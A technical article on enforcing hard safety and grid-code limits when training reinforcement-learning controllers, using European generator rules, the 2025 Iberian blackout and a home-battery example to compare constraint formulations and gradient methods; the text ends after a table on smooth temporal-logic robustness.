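# Hard safety and regulatory limits in the training of learned controllers

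## Learned controllers and the limits they must obey

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that runs a physical system and gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by an engineer. It may set how fast a battery charges, how the load is shared in a microgrid (a small electricity network that can run on its own) or how far the joint of a robot arm turns. Its designers want it to do something well, such as save money or finish a movement quickly, while staying within certain limits. Some of those limits must never be broken, because a breach damages equipment, endangers people or breaks the law. Training improves a score but does not enforce limits by default, so engineers have to add them.

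### How training shapes a controller

Most learned controllers of this kind come from reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. Time runs in steps. At each step the controller receives the *state*, a description of the system at that moment (battery charge, household demand, voltage, price), and returns an *action*, such as charging at 3 kW. The system moves to a new state and a number comes back, the *reward*, which measures how good the step was. The function that maps states to actions is the *policy*. In a neural network the policy depends on the network's weights, written together as θ. Adding up the rewards of a whole run gives the *return*:

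G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the weights to make the average return, J(θ), as large as possible.

The algorithm searches for better weights in small steps. During training the policy is usually partly random, so in the same state it sometimes charges at 2 kW and sometimes at 3 kW. After a batch of runs, the algorithm compares the returns and estimates the gradient ∇J(θ), the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the average return fastest. It then updates the weights, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α is a small step size, and starts a new batch. The update makes actions that preceded high returns more likely and the others less likely. Anything the reward leaves out has no effect on the gradient, so the policy doesn't learn to respect a limit that nobody has written into the training.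 The algorithm also learns which actions are bad by trying them, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a real power line.

### Where limits come from

Some limits are physical and cannot be broken. A battery cannot deliver energy it does not hold, however its controller was trained. Manufacturers also rate the current, voltage or temperature a device can take. A controller can exceed these ratings for a while, but doing so can wear out the device or start a fire. Laws and contracts add limits that may not correspond to any physical limit on the site. For example, a household can often draw more power than its connection agreement allows, and the first equipment to be damaged may be a transformer down the street.

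For electricity, much of the law is in grid codes, the binding technical rules for equipment that connects to a network. The European Union's code for generators is Regulation 2016/631, which the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, lists as in force. It sorts generators into types by size, and most duties increase with each larger type. In Continental Europe, national operators may set the minimum size no higher than 1 MW for type B, 50 MW for type C and 75 MW for type D.

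The European Commission's *Network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), a draft of 8 July 2026, would replace the current code and extend the rules to battery storage, which would have to comply both when it feeds power into the network and when it draws power out. A 5 kW home battery would fall under type A, which starts at 0.8 kW. Europalov's *Nettkode om nettilknytning av generatorer (revisjon)*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation, gives 25 August 2026 as the end of the feedback period. Giner Folqués of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, expects the new code to enter into force at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but there was no sign of adoption by early December. After adoption, most of the new requirements would not apply for two years, and existing generators would stay under the old technical rules until their owners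 significantly modernised them. Anyone who trains a controller for European equipment will therefore have to deal with both texts for a long time.

### The forms a grid-code rule takes

A rule's mathematical form matters more for training than its subject, because the form determines what information a controller needs to comply.

The simplest rule bounds the action itself. Under Article 15 of the code on EUR-Lex, the system operator sets ramping limits for type C generators, meaning limits on how fast their output may rise or fall. A program can check such a rule from the last action and the proposed one. Other action rules move with the state. When the grid's frequency climbs above a threshold between 50.2 and 50.5 Hz (the normal value is 50), a generator must cut its output in proportion to the excess. The proportion depends on a setting called droop, s, which the operator chooses between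 2% and 12%:

cut in output, as a share of reference power = (f − threshold) / (50 × s)

With a threshold of 50.2 Hz and a droop of 5%, a frequency of 50.7 Hz requires a 20% cut in active power (0.5 / 2.5). The resulting setpoint overrides every other active-power setpoint, so a controller trained to sell as much energy as possible must still follow it.

Many rules concern a state, such as voltage or frequency, that no single controller sets directly. The European rules oblige a generator to stay connected while the network's voltage or frequency is within a given band. The system operator is responsible for keeping the voltage in that band, with the generators' help. Engineers give voltages "per unit" (pu), as a fraction of a reference value, so on a 400 kV line 1.05 pu is 420 kV. On such lines in Continental Europe, the largest generators must be able to run without time limit between 0.90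 and 1.05 pu, and between 1.05 and 1.10 pu for a period that each operator sets between 20 and 60 minutes. They must also be able to run without time limit from 49.0 to 51.0 Hz, and for 30 minutes from 51.0 to 51.5 Hz. The Commission's draft would also require ten seconds of operation between 51.5 and 52.5 Hz. Where a band has a time limit, the controller's state must include the time already spent in the band, because a controller that receives only the present voltage cannot tell minute 5 from minute 65.

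A fault-ride-through rule replaces the band with a curve. When lightning or a fallen tree short-circuits a line, the voltage nearby collapses until switches isolate the fault. If every generator in the area disconnected at that moment, a small fault would cause a large power shortage. The code therefore requires each operator to set a lower voltage limit that changes over time, within set ranges. For a type B solar or wind park, the limit starts at 0.05 to 0.15 pu, stays there for 0.14 to 0.15 seconds (0.25 at most) and rises to 0.85 pu by 1.5 to 3 seconds. The park must stay connected and run stably as long as the voltage is above the curve, so whether it may disconnect at 0.5 pu depends on how long ago the fault began.

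Equipment ratings often use rolling averages, because cables and transformers heat up over minutes and can carry a short overload. The closest equivalent in the generator rules is a set of limits on how fast frequency may change. Under the European Commission's draft, solar parks, wind parks and other units without a synchronous machine must withstand 4 Hz/s over 0.25 seconds, 2 Hz/s over 0.5 seconds, 1.5 Hz/s over 1 second and 1.25 Hz/s over 2 seconds. A controller or relay that reacts to the instantaneous rate would sometimes disconnect when the average over the window is still within bounds.

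Finally, a limit can apply to the total across several devices, so compliance can't be checked from any one device alone. The draft applies its requirements at the connection point unless it provides otherwise, and the effect on the network there is the total of everything behind that point. When the draft assigns a type to units of the same technology at one connection point, it counts them together if they form one economic unit, with an exception for electric vehicles in a charging park.

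These rules can conflict, so the 2016 code ranks them. For generators of type B and above, the owner must put protection of the network and the generator first, then synthetic inertia (a fast response that imitates a heavy spinning rotor), then frequency control, then power restrictions, and ramping limits last. Electrical protection also takes precedence over operational controls, including learned controllers, so some of what keeps a generator safe stays outside the learned controller by law.

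### What a voltage limit protects against

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost electricity. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls this the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. Excess voltage destroys insulation, so generators have relays that disconnect them above a threshold. Operators hold the voltage down largely through reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing work. A plant that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby.

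Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the active power they delivered, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW in the minute before the collapse. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage, disconnecting 355 MW. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces within the next two seconds. Each loss further reduced absorption and raised the voltage, which triggered more disconnections. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of the continental grid. Parts of Spain were without power for 16 hours.

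The limits themselves contributed to this. Elsewhere in Europe the 400 kV network operates between 380 and 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV, under a procedure that Digital Substation, a trade publication, dates to 1998. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The gap between the highest voltage the operator could lawfully run and the voltage at which a plant could lawfully disconnect was therefore 5 kV for some plants and zero for others. With an upper limit of 420 kV, it would have been 15 or 20 kV.

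Some plants disconnected even sooner. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements, and that some units had relays set below the lawful threshold. A relay that trips early protects its own plant but makes conditions worse for the others. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the early wave tripped, so bad settings can't be assumed to explain the whole cascade.

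Automatic load shedding, the last line of defence, worked as designed but did not help. It disconnects customers when there is too little generation and frequency drops. Here the problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. More inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), quotes the panel's finding that the key phenomenon was ineffective voltage control. Spain has since changed its rules so that renewable plants can help control voltage. Trade associations quoted in PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) say this reform has been fully in place since 17 March 2026. The Commission's draft would also require small type A units to ride through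 overvoltage.

Little of this would show up in the reward of a controller trained on a single plant. A solar park earns more by cutting its output quickly when the price drops, but the resulting rise in voltage affects its neighbours. ENTSO-E's panel found that such fast changes, in plants without ramping limits, could move the voltage about as much as switching a piece of grid equipment. A simulator that contains only one plant and a price series cannot represent a blackout, so the limit has to come from outside the reward the owner cares about. It also has to hold on the rare occasions when the network is already close to failure.

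### A battery with one limit

A much smaller case is enough to compare methods. A house is using 8 kW, and its connection agreement allows it to draw at most 10 kW from the grid. Its battery power, a, can range from −5 kW (full discharge) to +5 kW (full charge). Electricity is cheap at this hour, so each kilowatt of charging adds 1 to the reward, which equals a. The house draws 8 + a kW from the grid, so a must not exceed 2 kW.

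| Battery action a (kW) | Drawn from grid (kW) | Reward | Excess over limit (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| +5 | 13 | 5 | 3 |

The best lawful action is +2, but training without a constraint ends at +5. Suppose the policy for this state is a single number that starts at 0, and each update moves it by 0.5 times the gradient of the reward. That gradient is 1 everywhere, so each update adds 0.5. The action reaches +2 after four updates. The gradient is the same past that point, so the action keeps rising until it reaches +5 after ten updates, where the battery's own rating stops it and the house draws 13 kW.

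The example has two kinds of limit. The battery's ±5 kW limit bounds the action itself. The 10 kW limit bounds the sum of the household's demand and the battery's power, and the controller sets only the battery's power. If demand falls to 4 kW, charging at 5 kW becomes allowed. At 9 kW of demand, the battery can charge at no more than 1 kW, and at 12 kW it must discharge at 2 kW or more. Above 15 kW, no battery action keeps the house within its limit.

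With demand back at 8 kW, an engineer has four places to put the rule that a must not exceed 2. The objective can deduct from the reward for every kilowatt above the limit. The training algorithm can treat the rule as a constraint separate from the reward and adjust for breaches as it updates the weights. The network can have a final layer that turns any raw value into one no higher than +2. Or the network can still output +5, and a separate check between it and the battery can send +2 instead.

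## What it means for a limit to be hard

The rule that the action a must not exceed 2 kW is clear if the controller acts only once and always in the same way. A trained policy acts thousands of times, its choices may be partly random, and household demand changes from one step to the next. The limit can then apply to the average of a, to the probability of a breach, or to every single step, and a policy that meets it in one sense can badly violate it in another.

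Suppose that when demand is 8 kW, a policy charges at 5 kW 70% of the time and discharges at 5 kW the rest of the time. The house draws 13 kW while charging and 3 kW while discharging, for an average of 10 kW. The average reward is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2, the same as for a policy that always charges at 2 kW. Both policies also have the same average import, so a rule about the average can't distinguish them, even though the first overloads the connection 70% of the time.

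### Four definitions

The definitions all use a cost cₜ, which records at each step t whether the policy broke the limit (1 or 0) or by how much. The cost is never negative, and the proofs in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) rely on this assumption. In the battery example, if the cost were import minus 10 kW, each discharge would count as −7 and offset breaches of 3 kW. When negative values are set to zero, discharging no longer offsets breaches, and the 70% policy has an average cost of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 kW per step.

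A run has steps 0 to n. E stands for the average over many runs and P for a probability. The *expected-cost constraint* caps the average total:

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ] ≤ d

The threshold d works as a budget. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Adding a cost and a budget turns this into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Most algorithms for safe reinforcement learning start from the CMDP.

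The *chance constraint* applies to the run as a whole:

P(cₜ = 0 at every step from 0 to n) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the share of runs in which the engineer tolerates a breach. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, point out that requiring a whole run to be free of breaches with probability 1 − δ is stricter than requiring that probability at each step separately. A controller that decides once a minute and complies with 99% probability each time, independently, has almost no chance of getting through the 1,440 steps of a day without a breach. The time span also matters, because a 1% chance of a breach each day becomes a 97% chance over a year if the days are independent.

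The *state-wise constraint* allows no exceptions:

cₜ = 0 at every step of every run

Strictly, "every run" means with probability 1. An equivalent version limits the largest cost along a run instead of the sum, which is what engineers usually mean by a hard limit. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this version.

*Staying among recoverable states* requires more foresight:

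sₜ ∈ V at every step, where V = {s : from s, some policy keeps the cost at 0 from then on, with probability 1}

The set V is the viability kernel. A state can lie outside it long before anything goes wrong.

### Which constraint implies which

A policy that meets the state-wise constraint also meets the chance constraint for any δ and has zero expected cost. Conversely, a policy with zero expected cost meets the state-wise constraint. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO* that costs that are never negative can average zero only if there are no breaches. With any positive budget, the expected-cost constraint is weaker than the state-wise one.

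How much weaker depends on the size of the budget. Let N be the number of breaches in a run. Every run with a breach adds at least 1 to the total count, so the share of such runs cannot exceed the average count:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

By Markov's inequality, the probability that a run contains any breach is at most the expected number of breaches per run. Wachi and colleagues reach the same bound by summing the probability of a breach at each step. An expected count of at most 0.01 therefore guarantees that at least 99% of runs are free of breaches. A chance constraint, which limits the probability of any breach in a run, bounds the expected count only loosely, since a single bad run can contain a breach at every step.

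Four policies for the battery, each in runs of ten steps with demand fixed at 8 kW, show how far the measures can diverge:

| Policy | Average import (kW) | Expected breaches per run | Chance of any breach in a run | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| At each step, +5 with 70% probability, otherwise −5 | 10 | 7 | over 99.999% | 2 |
| +5 throughout one run in 100, +2 in all other runs | 10.03 | 0.1 | 1% | 2.03 |
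| At each step, +5 with 1% probability, otherwise +2 | 10.03 | 0.1 | 9.6% | 2.03 |

The last two policies have the same expected count, so Markov's inequality bounds the chance of a breach at 10% for both. This bound is close to the true chance when breaches are scattered across runs, but ten times too high when they are bunched into one run. An engineer who wants at most a 1% chance of a breach and enforces it by capping the expected count at 0.01 would reject the bunched policy, although it meets the 1% limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves that capping the expected count limits the chance of a breach, and stresses that the two constraints are not equivalent.

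The budgets in common use are too large for Markov's inequality to help. In Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks used to compare algorithms, runs last up to 1,000 steps and the customary budget is 25. The inequality then bounds the probability of a breach by 25, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A robot that enters a forbidden zone for one step in every run breaks the limit every time but stays well within the budget.

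A policy can also meet a limit on average cost and still have some very bad runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average is 10, well under a budget of 25. They tested five standard algorithms on three Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, with 100 runs per trained policy, and found that the worst tenth of runs had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task they report, though, the average over all runs was also above the budget. In the exception, an algorithm called CPO had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. It also performed the task poorly, with a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other methods.

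A budget can still be a hard limit if every run must meet it, not just the average. According to *FISAR* (2020), per-step limits can be rewritten as a limit on the total, but a run's budget cannot be divided among its steps in advance. Wachi and colleagues instead use a changing threshold, so the cost of each step may not exceed the remaining budget. If a connection tolerated 15 minutes of overload a day, the controller's state would include the minutes left, and once those ran out the 10 kW limit would apply without exception. The time-limited voltage bands in the European grid code require similar tracking. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this kind of threshold while the controller is running, because a budget met in expectation can still allow individual unsafe actions.

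### Breaches late in a run

Many algorithms do not add up the costs as they stand. They apply a discount factor, as they do for rewards:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a breach at step 500 has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. A policy that is certain to break the limit at step 500, but complies at every other step, therefore meets a threshold of 0.01 on the discounted sum of breaches. An engineer could easily mistake that threshold for a 1% chance of a breach.

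*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a tolerated breach rate into a threshold on the discounted sum of breaches. For breaches at 10% of steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. The conversion assumes that breaches occur evenly over the run. If they don't, a battery controller could comply for 230 steps, then breach its limit by drawing 13 kW at every later step, and its discounted sum would still be only about 9.9.

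Paternain and colleagues show how to restore the guarantee up to a chosen step n, but not beyond it. Every breach up to step n has a weight of at least γⁿ, so keeping the expected discounted breach count at or below γⁿδ keeps the chance of a breach in those steps at or below δ. With γ = 0.99, limiting that chance to 1% over 500 steps requires a threshold of about 0.000066.

Mestres and colleagues kept the discounting because their robots learned better with it, and they calculated how much it weakens the safety guarantee. Their bound on the chance of a breach is δ times a factor that grows with the length of the run. Their humanoid robot makes 50 decisions a second in runs of ten seconds, or 500 steps. With δ set at a nominal 1%, a discount factor of 0.99 would give a bound of about 30%, while 0.999 would give 1.3%. Engineers usually choose the discount factor for other reasons, but a small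 change in it can determine whether the guaranteed bound is close to the nominal figure.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that, if each run can fail only once, a discounted constraint equals a chance constraint averaged over run lengths, with weights that shrink geometrically as the runs get longer. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance of stopping after every step. The average run would then last 100 steps, and only about one in 150 would get past step 500. This models a robot that someone may switch off at any moment reasonably well, but it poorly models a battery inverter that has to comply for ten years.

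### States from which a breach is certain

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 39 m away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so it will hit the wall at 3 m/s or more whatever the controller does. Under full braking, the impact comes after 3.4 seconds. The car breaks no limit before then and the state-wise cost stays at zero, so a braking test that ended after three seconds would show no violation.

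Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, call a state unviable if it is not itself a failure but inevitably leads to one. For a car with speed v and x metres to go, the viability kernel contains every state with v² ≤ 10x. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, give the equivalent definition for systems that move continuously rather than in steps.

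A car inside the kernel can still leave it. At 41 m the car can stop with a metre to spare, but if the controller waits a tenth of a second before braking, the car covers 2 m and can no longer stop in time. So even while the car can still stop, the controller must choose only actions that lead to another recoverable state.

Over an endless run, the state-wise and recoverability constraints admit the same policies, because a policy that leaves the kernel must eventually fail. However, they detect mistakes at different times. The state-wise cost rises only at the wall, while a recoverability check fails as soon as the stopping distance exceeds the distance left. Checking the next action detects the error while the controller can still brake in time. On a run of limited length, recoverability is also stricter, because it excludes policies that finish without a breach but in a state where a later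 breach is unavoidable.

The battery can also be in a state from which a violation is unavoidable. Suppose demand is 8 kW at 4 p.m. and will be 12 kW from 5 to 7 p.m. During those two hours the battery must supply at least 2 kW, or 4 kWh in all. Between 4 and 5 p.m. it can charge at no more than 2 kW, which adds 2 kWh (ignoring losses). A battery that holds less than 2 kWh at 4 p.m. is therefore outside the recoverable set, even though the house is drawing only 8 kW. With 1 kWh, the battery runs out at 6:30 p.m. even under the best possible control. With exactly 2 kWh, the controller must choose +2 for the whole hour, because the connection limit rules out any higher action and recoverability rules out any lower one.

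This calculation needs a bound on demand. If demand might at any time rise above 15 kW, the most the battery can handle, no state would be recoverable. Nor would any state be recoverable under a statistical model that gives every level of demand some probability, however small. The engineer then has to settle for a chance constraint or bound the demand by other means, such as a relay that disconnects the electric heating.

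It also helps to decide in advance what the controller should do outside the recoverable set. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, accept that nothing can enforce a hard limit there, and switch the objective from earning reward to minimizing the worst future violation. Under that objective, at a demand of 16 kW, the battery would discharge at full power and the house would draw 11 kW from the grid. Shields, which correct unsafe actions, depend on computing or approximating the recoverable set.

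### During training or only after deployment

Training produces a series of policies, and a limit can apply only to the last one or to every one that acts on the real system. In a real house, the unconstrained training described earlier would overload the connection from the fifth update onward.

Even a training method that ends at the right answer has this problem. A policy centred on the +2 kW limit with symmetric random variation exceeds it about half the time. If the variation reaches 1 kW in each direction, the centre has to stay at +1 kW while the policy is learning, which halves the reward.

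Wagner and colleagues require only the deployed policy to be safe, and assume that training takes place in a simulator or under controlled conditions. According to Wachi and colleagues, whether an algorithm also aims for safety during training tends to depend on the type of constraint. Algorithms for budgets over a whole run usually aim for compliance after training has converged, while algorithms for per-step limits typically try to guarantee it during training as well. Training on recorded data avoids the question of safety during training, because the learner never acts on the system, but it requires enough data. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers the most demanding case, where constraints must hold with probability 1 throughout training, and mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as applications.

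A controller in that position has to be safe before it has learned anything. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some prior knowledge of the system. They assume a rough model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe for every system within that bound. For the battery, "never charge" would qualify as long as demand stays below 10 kW. Their guarantee covers every policy tried during learning, but it limits only the expected cost, and they acknowledge that a single run may exceed the budget.

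For a controller that goes on learning after installation, the distinction disappears, because each new policy it tries is already in service.

### When an average is enough

The expected-cost constraint is right for limits on harm that adds up across runs, because a saving in one run makes up for an excess in another. Wagner and colleagues give wear and the consumption of resources as examples. If each full charging cycle ages a battery by about the same small amount, 1.2 cycles on one day and 0.8 on the next do roughly as much harm as one on each day. The same is true of a carbon budget, which limits total tonnage.

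A fleet operator may care about average fuel consumption, but a tank limits the fuel available for each trip. Wagner and colleagues give the example of a robot that must complete its mission before its battery is empty, which seems more like the tank's limit. If the robot needs 80% of its charge on average but sometimes needs 110%, it will be stranded on those missions, so a limit on every run would suit it better than a limit on the average.

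An expected-cost constraint is unsuitable for catastrophic limits because, as *SteinGate* (2026) argues, a policy can offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs. Light loads on other days do not repair a burnt-out transformer. Adding up costs also treats 3 kW of excess for an hour the same as 30 kW for six minutes, although the larger overload is much more likely to trip the main breaker.

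*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) describes another defect of constraints on averages. Under them, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state the system has reached. Suppose a controller is allowed an average of 0.1 breaches per run, each run lasts a day, and electricity is very cheap on one day in ten. A policy that breaks the limit once on each cheap day, and never on other days, meets the constraint exactly. On the morning of a cheap day, however, the expected number of breaches is 1, ten times the allowed average, and the policy satisfies the constraint only because it complies on the other nine days. Constraints that apply to each run separately do not have this defect.

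Wagner and colleagues go further and argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so a positive budget is a tuning parameter presented as a safety requirement. This argument is persuasive for the customary budget of 25, which has no obvious physical meaning, but less so for small probabilities. Where demand has no upper bound, a zero probability of breach is unachievable and someone has to choose a δ, but a regulator can at least judge what a 1% chance of a breach per year would mean.

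The expected-cost constraint is still useful. It has the same mathematical form as the return, so existing algorithms can optimise it with few changes. A chance constraint gives the learner only a yes or no for each run. Mestres and colleagues found that using it directly tended to stall training, so they switched to a per-step cost with a budget small enough to imply the chance constraint, apart from the correction for discounting. For the battery, with runs of ten steps and a tolerated chance of 1%, that budget is 0.01 breaches per run, or one breach per thousand steps.

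## Turning a written rule into a quantity with a gradient

A cost that is 1 when the policy breaks the limit and 0 otherwise is called an indicator function. For the battery at 8 kW of demand, the indicator is 0 for every action up to +2 kW and 1 for every action above that. Its slope is zero on both sides of the limit and undefined at the limit, so it gives training no direction in which to move the action.

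Suppose an engineer deducts 100 from the reward for any breach. The best action is now +2, since +5 earns 5 − 100 = −95. But subtracting a constant does not change a slope, so the gradient of the objective is still 1 on both sides of the limit. At the jump itself, software that computes derivatives normally returns 1 as well. The action therefore rises by 0.5 per update, passes +2 and ends at +5, as it did without the deduction, and a larger deduction would not change this.

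### The probability of a breach has a gradient

Methods that differentiate the cost with respect to the action, as this one does, cannot train a controller directly on a hard rule. Direct training is possible when the policy is partly random, because training then changes the probabilities of its actions. The cost of a single action jumps at the limit, but the probability of a breach changes smoothly. If the battery's action follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 kW (ignoring the battery's own rating), the chance of exceeding +2 kW is 2.3% when the mean is 0, 16% when it is +1 kW and 50% when it is +2 kW.

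The likelihood-ratio identity gives the gradient of this probability:

∇P(breach) = E[ 1{breach} × (∇log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇log π(a₁|s₁) + …) ]

Here 1{breach} is the indicator for the whole run, and π(a|s) is the probability (or density) with which the policy picks action a in state s. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the system's probability for each next state. The gradient of any probability p equals p × ∇log p, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The system's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's weights. An engineer can therefore estimate the gradient from recorded runs, without a formula for the system or differentiating the rule.

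If a battery's actions have a mean of +1 kW and a standard deviation of 1 kW, 15.9% of them exceed the limit, and those actions average 2.53 kW. With this standard deviation, ∇log π is the action minus the mean, which averages 1.53 for the actions that exceed the limit. Multiplying 0.159 by 1.53 gives 0.24, so raising the mean by 0.01 kW raises the chance of exceeding the limit by about 0.24 percentage points.

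*Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2022) describes its formula as the first explicit gradient for this kind of constraint. Mestres and colleagues have since shown that the formula, which they trace to a 1990 paper by Peter Glynn, applies to any bounded function of a whole run. An indicator of whether the run broke a rule is one such function, so controllers can be trained on hard rules.

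The identity requires some randomness in the policy. As the randomness shrinks, the smooth curve turns back into a jump. With a mean of +1 kW and a standard deviation of only 0.1 kW, the chance of a breach is below one in 10²², so no feasible number of runs would contain one.

### The cost of sampling rare breaches

Even at much higher breach rates, sampling is expensive. *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025) gives the standard formula for the relative error when one estimates a probability p from n independent runs:

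relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

If p is 1 in 10,000, estimating it with an error of 10% takes about a million runs, of which about 100 contain a breach. If each run lasts a day, that is 2,700 years of operation for one house. A simulator can go faster, but every update changes the policy, so each one needs a new estimate. With only 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance of seeing no breach. The estimate is then zero, which *Safe Start* (2026) calls a lousy estimate of a small probability, and the estimated gradient is also zero.

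The choice of formula also affects how many samples are needed. The chances of a breach and of a safe run add up to 1, so the same gradient can be estimated from the breaches or, with the sign reversed, from the safe runs. For a single battery decision with a mean of −1.72 kW and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach, estimating the gradient to within 10% takes about a million samples if the average counts only the breaches, but about 640 million if it counts only the safe runs, because their many large terms almost cancel. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) proved in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a version of their gradient that uses a learned estimate of future safety has lower variance than the original.

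Liu and Feng generalise the problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022). When only one sample in a million carries information about safety, the rest can add enough noise to multiply the variance of the gradient by a million. Training on the informative samples alone would solve this, but someone has to find them first. They should include near-misses as well as crashes, because near-misses show which actions avoided a crash.

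Importance sampling deliberately collects dangerous cases more often than they occur, then weights the data to correct for this. If dangerous days make up 0.1% of the year but half of the training data, each one gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary day a weight of about 2. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, trained a model to score how likely a scenario was to end in failure, then collected more of the high-scoring ones. Failure rates fell by 59–67% in walking and manipulation tasks, and by 8–25% on benchmarks for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Better sampling does not account for all of the reduction, because most of their systems also switched between two policies according to the predicted risk. Reweighting can't recover scenarios that nobody collected, and Liu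 and Feng warn that its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### Measuring the distance to the limit

Most engineers avoid these problems by replacing the indicator with a surrogate, a quantity that changes gradually and provides information in every run. The simplest surrogate is the size of the excess, which is max(0, a − 2) for the battery. At +5 kW its slope is 1, so any reduction in the action lowers the surrogate. How heavily to weigh it against the reward is a separate question.

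Penalising the total excess instead of the number of breaches changes what training optimises. A policy that exceeds the limit by 0.1 kW in each of ten steps has a total excess of 1, while one that exceeds it once by 3 kW has a total of 3. The first policy scores better under the surrogate, although it breaks the rule ten times as often. Squaring the excess makes this worse, because the slope falls from 6 at +5 kW to 0.02 at +2.01 kW, so training barely discourages small breaches. The size of the excess may still describe the harm better than a count of breaches for a transformer that heats up gradually, but the count matters for a relay that trips at a threshold.

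The excess is also zero below the limit, so a policy at +1.99 kW incurs no penalty. A surrogate can use the margin, 2 − a, to discourage actions that come close to the limit. Mestres and colleagues did this for their humanoid robot. Their cost still jumps when the robot becomes unsafe, but within the safe region it falls gradually with distance from the boundary. The smoothed cost is never lower than the exact cost, so a policy that meets the budget under the smoothed cost also meets it under the exact one.

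### Rules that extend over time

A rule such as "reach full charge by 7 a.m. and never exceed 10 kW on the way" covers many time steps, so a margin at one step cannot describe it. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such rules. It combines margins with the operators "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until", and gives every run a robustness score that is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the time window, because one violation is enough to break the rule, while "eventually" takes the largest, because one good step is enough to satisfy it. Similarly, "and" takes the minimum of the scores it combines, and "or" takes the maximum.

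Suppose a house draws 9.8, 9.75 and 9.7 kW in three successive steps. Its margins under the rule "always stay within 10 kW" are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 kW, and the rule's robustness is the smallest of these, 0.2 kW. Only the first step affects this score. In a run of 1,440 steps, 1,439 would get no gradient. *Time to Reason* (2026) attributes unreliable training under exact minima and maxima to this dependence on a single observation.

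The usual remedy is a smooth minimum:

smooth min = −(1/k) × log(e^(−k·m₁) + e^(−k·m₂) + …)

The m's are the margins and k sets the sharpness. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) shows that the result is never above the true minimum and is at most log(n)/k below it for n margins. The table gives the score for the three steps and each step's share of the gradient.

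| Method | Score | Share for 0.2 | Share for 0.25 | Share for 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 0.2 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth, k = 1 | −0.85 | 35.0% | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| Smooth, k = 10 | 0.13 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| Smooth, k = 100 | 0.1999 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| Sparsemax, γ = 0.1 | 0.194 | 75% | 25% | 0 |

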